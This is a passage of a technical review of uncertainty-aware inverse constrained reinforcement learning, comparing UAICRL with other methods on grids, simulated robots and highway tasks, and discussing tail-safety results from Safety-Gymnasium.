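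The grids were 7 × 7, with eight directions of movement and three arrangements of forbidden cells. A random action replaced the agent's choice in either 1% or 0.1% of steps. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, first at 1% noise and then at 0.1%.

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.84 |
| BC2L | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.52 |
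| ICRL | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| VICRL | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| UAICRL | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 0.38 |

UAICRL had the lowest violation rate in all six cases and earned the most reward in five. The exception was the second grid at 1% noise, where BC2L earned 0.716 and UAICRL 0.683. A run earned 1 for reaching the goal without a violation and 0 otherwise, so these rewards should be close to success rates. If they are, between 22% and 30% of UAICRL's runs at 1% noise neither broke the rule nor reached the goal.

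Most of VICRL's violations must have come from the learned constraint or the policy, not from random actions. At 1% noise, fewer than 10% of ten-step walks contain a random action, yet VICRL broke the rule in 33% to 45% of runs. UAICRL's advantage on the grids is therefore evidence of better learning, but only weak evidence that its caution about random actions was responsible.

### UAICRL on robots

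For the five simulated robots, Xu and Liu added random noise to every transition and trained each method with four random seeds. The next table gives the results at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.1, with the variation between seeds after the ± sign. The reward includes only what the robot collected before its first violation.

| Robot | α | Violations, UAICRL | Violations, VICRL | Reward, UAICRL | Reward, best other method |
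|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.21 | 1,714 | 615 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.42 ± 0.17 | 0.37 ± 0.17 | 1,314 | 965 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 222 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 177 | 106 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

UAICRL earned the most reward on every robot, but it clearly reduced violations on only two. The difference on Half-Cheetah is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with four seeds. On Ant, UAICRL's violation rate was 0.05 higher than VICRL's, which is well within the variation between seeds. GACL had the lowest violation rate there, at 0.29, but earned a reward of only 388.

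Results on the other three robots provide little evidence about safety. No method violated the constraint on Walker, so there were no violations to reduce. Swimmer moves forward more easily than backward, and its forbidden region lies ahead. Xu and Liu say that agents struggle on Swimmer even when they know the true constraint.

Pendulum is a strange test at this noise level. The cart earns at least 0.1 for every step, so a total of 0.26 means the average run lasted fewer than three steps before the cart crossed the limit or the pole fell. The limit is only 0.015 to the left of the centre, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Some of the UAICRL runs counted as safe may have ended because the pole fell before the cart could cross the limit.

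UAICRL clearly reduced violations only on the two robots with α = 0.25. The other three used 0.95, which is nearly risk-neutral under Xu and Liu's printed definition. Jasonxu1225 published instructions with the code but didn't state in them which convention the code follows. If 0.95 instead meant the worst 5% of outcomes, UAICRL would have been most cautious on the three robots where it did not clearly reduce violations.

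The printed definition also casts doubt on Xu and Liu's explanation of the Walker results. Late in training, rewards kept rising for UAICRL and for the variant without generated trajectories, but levelled off or fell for the other methods. Xu and Liu credit the risk-sensitive constraint, which they say taught the robot early on to keep a safe distance. Under the printed definition, however, the constraint is barely risk-sensitive at α = 0.95. The distributional critic might still have helped in another way, for example by making the cost estimates more stable.

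### The highway and the ablations

The highway task used recordings of human drivers, a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and random noise in the agent's actions. UAICRL earned the highest reward with few violations. GACL had even fewer violations but was too cautious to earn much reward. BC2L, ICRL and VICRL earned high rewards but had more violations. Xu and Liu show these results as training curves and don't give final numbers.

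The next test added a minimum distance between cars to the speed limit. The demonstrations came from an agent that obeyed both rules, instead of from the human recordings. UAICRL again earned the highest reward while rarely violating either rule. Rewards were much lower than with the speed limit alone, but violations did not increase.

Xu and Liu ran two ablations, one without the risk-sensitive constraint and one without the generated trajectories. Both variants generally did better than the older methods on the robots, so neither component accounts for the whole improvement. The generated trajectories helped most on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker, the three robots with larger observations.

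Neither variant drops the entropy term while keeping the generated trajectories, so it's unclear whether the measure of epistemic uncertainty contributed anything or whether the additional training data accounts for the entire effect. This matters because, as shown earlier, the entropy term rewards the network for uncertain predictions.

Xu and Liu also tested agents that were given the true constraint, so that only the policy step could go wrong. They compared PPO-Lagrange with two versions of UAICRL's policy method, one using the mean cost and one using CVaR at α = 0.25. In most cases CVaR led to fewer violations than the mean, but it sometimes made the agent so cautious that it collected little reward.

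This is the clearest evidence that the distributional critic can help with aleatoric uncertainty. It also shows that separating the two kinds of uncertainty isn't enough to produce the right amount of caution, since an agent that knows the constraint perfectly can still be too cautious.

### When more noise did not hurt

According to Xu and Liu, more noise sometimes did no harm because the distributional critic detects large amounts of noise more easily than small amounts.

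The grid results don't support this explanation very well. In 6 of the 15 comparisons, the violation rate was lower at 1% noise than at 0.1%. Five of those six came from methods without a distributional critic.

Some changes are also too large for random actions alone to have caused. In a ten-step walk, raising the noise from 0.1% to 1% increases the chance of at least one random action by less than nine percentage points. But GACL's violation rate on the first grid fell by 24 points, and VICRL's rose by 16. Either the noise changed what the methods learned, or training results varied a lot between runs. Xu and Liu don't report standard deviations for the grids, so it's hard to tell which.

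The demonstrators are another possible explanation. The code's instructions show how to train the robots' demonstrators at a chosen noise level. If demonstrators trained with more noise stayed farther from the forbidden region, their demonstrations would leave a wider gap, and every learner might infer a stricter constraint, with or without a distributional critic. Using the same demonstrations at all noise levels would test this. Xu and Liu's own explanation could be tested by comparing the critic's predictions with thousands of simulated restarts, as in the audit of learned distributions.

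### What the design leaves open

Xu and Liu varied the noise but not the number of demonstrations, which was always 10 for Half-Cheetah and 50 for the other robots. They say they deliberately controlled both to create both kinds of uncertainty. But because the number was fixed, their results can't show whether generated trajectories help less when there are more real ones, as they should if they make up for missing data. A run took only two to four hours, so further tests would have been feasible. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* did vary the number of demonstrations.

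A better experiment would combine several noise levels with several numbers of demonstrations. If CVaR addresses noise and the generated trajectories address scarce data, removing CVaR should do more harm as noise increases, and removing the generated trajectories should do more harm as demonstrations become scarce. If the harm from removing either one stays about the same across these conditions, the components may be improving training in some more general way.

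No experiment deliberately swapped the two kinds of uncertainty either. One could train two agents on the same set of candidate constraints, with one agent facing a new candidate at every step and the other keeping the same candidate for a whole run. Their average costs would match, but only the second would treat doubt about the rule as lasting. Any difference in their behaviour would show the effect of the confusion on that task.

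The results also come from a single research group, and independent tests of UAICRL are hard to find. Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning, from June 2024, compared its method with GACL, BC2L, ICRL and VICRL, but not with UAICRL. Zhang and colleagues cite UAICRL but didn't run it. They note that uncertainty-aware methods still have to collect data in the environment, and they compared only methods that learn from fixed recordings. Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe UAICRL without testing it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues still call epistemic uncertainty a critical problem for the field.

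### One method, opposite failures

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested VICRL, which models only epistemic uncertainty, on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which simulated robots face hazards. They recorded 40 human demonstrations per task and trained each method with three random seeds. Their own method, SafeQIL, limits the value of an unfamiliar state using the value of a similar demonstrated one, without inferring an explicit constraint. Each cell in the table gives the average cost per run, then the reward.

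| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Drive to buttons | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
| Push an object with a car | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

VICRL worked very well on the task with a simple boundary. On the two car tasks it avoided most constraint violations but failed to complete the task, and on the first task it was less safe than an agent with no constraint. A bias in one direction therefore can't explain both its violations and its excessive caution.

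The experiment doesn't isolate VICRL's lack of a model for chance as the cause of the error. Papadopoulos and Vouros chose VICRL's main settings on the first task and adjusted only one coefficient for the others. They also didn't report how its constraint changed with more demonstrations or less noise, checks that could identify the error.

### When the cost tail can be controlled

Before blaming either kind of confusion, a designer should also check whether the agent could control its worst outcomes if it knew the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using Safety-Gymnasium tasks with known costs. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes averaged no more than the cost budget of 25.

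They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks. None of the policies was tail-safe, and the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, in which a robot must reach goals among hazards, one algorithm had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, compared with over 25 for the best algorithms.

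PointGoal1 is the same kind of task as the first one in the previous table. One of the standard algorithms averaged a cost of 48 there even when given the true cost, almost the same as the 49 that Papadopoulos and Vouros report for an agent with no constraint. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differed, but it suggests that much of VICRL's trouble on that task may have had nothing to do with an incorrectly inferred constraint.

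Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint in 38 training runs:

- switching from reward to safety wherever a critic predicts a violation
- telling the agent how much of its budget is left
- raising the penalty according to the worst recent episodes
- penalising the upper quantiles of a distributional cost critic

The last of these is closest to UAICRL. All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

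Locomotion tasks, in which robots must walk or run without exceeding a speed limit, gave very different results. A method that combines a distributional cost critic with optimistic exploration was tail-safe on every seed for three of the four robots, and on four of five seeds for the fourth. On Half-Cheetah it earned a return of 2,868 with no cost in any test episode. A standard algorithm earned 3,255 there, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged a cost of 597.

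CVaR wasn't essential to this success. On the two robots where Tetteh and Fleming removed parts of the method, a version that penalised average cost was also tail-safe on every seed. On one of them, Hopper, it earned more than the full method. So when a method with a distributional critic has a safe tail, its sensitivity to risk may not be the reason.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In their tests, 100% of episodes on Half-Cheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d stayed within budget and had high returns. On a navigation task with buttons, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

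Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of them must be within budget, and so must the other 90, whose costs are no higher. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes out of 100. The experiments also show that the locomotion policies achieved this while still earning high returns.

The cause is less certain. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. In a test with one seed on PointGoal1, the average cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. But the result with two hazards didn't fit the trend, and the tail was unsafe even with one hazard.

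The navigation tasks can be done safely, despite these failures. In the recordings that Papadopoulos and Vouros collected, people driving by keyboard had no violations. Their average reward was 11.4 on the goal task and 14.1 on the car task with buttons, where none of the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested averaged more than 4. The recordings may leave out failed attempts, but they include safe and reasonably successful runs, which the algorithms have yet to learn to produce reliably.
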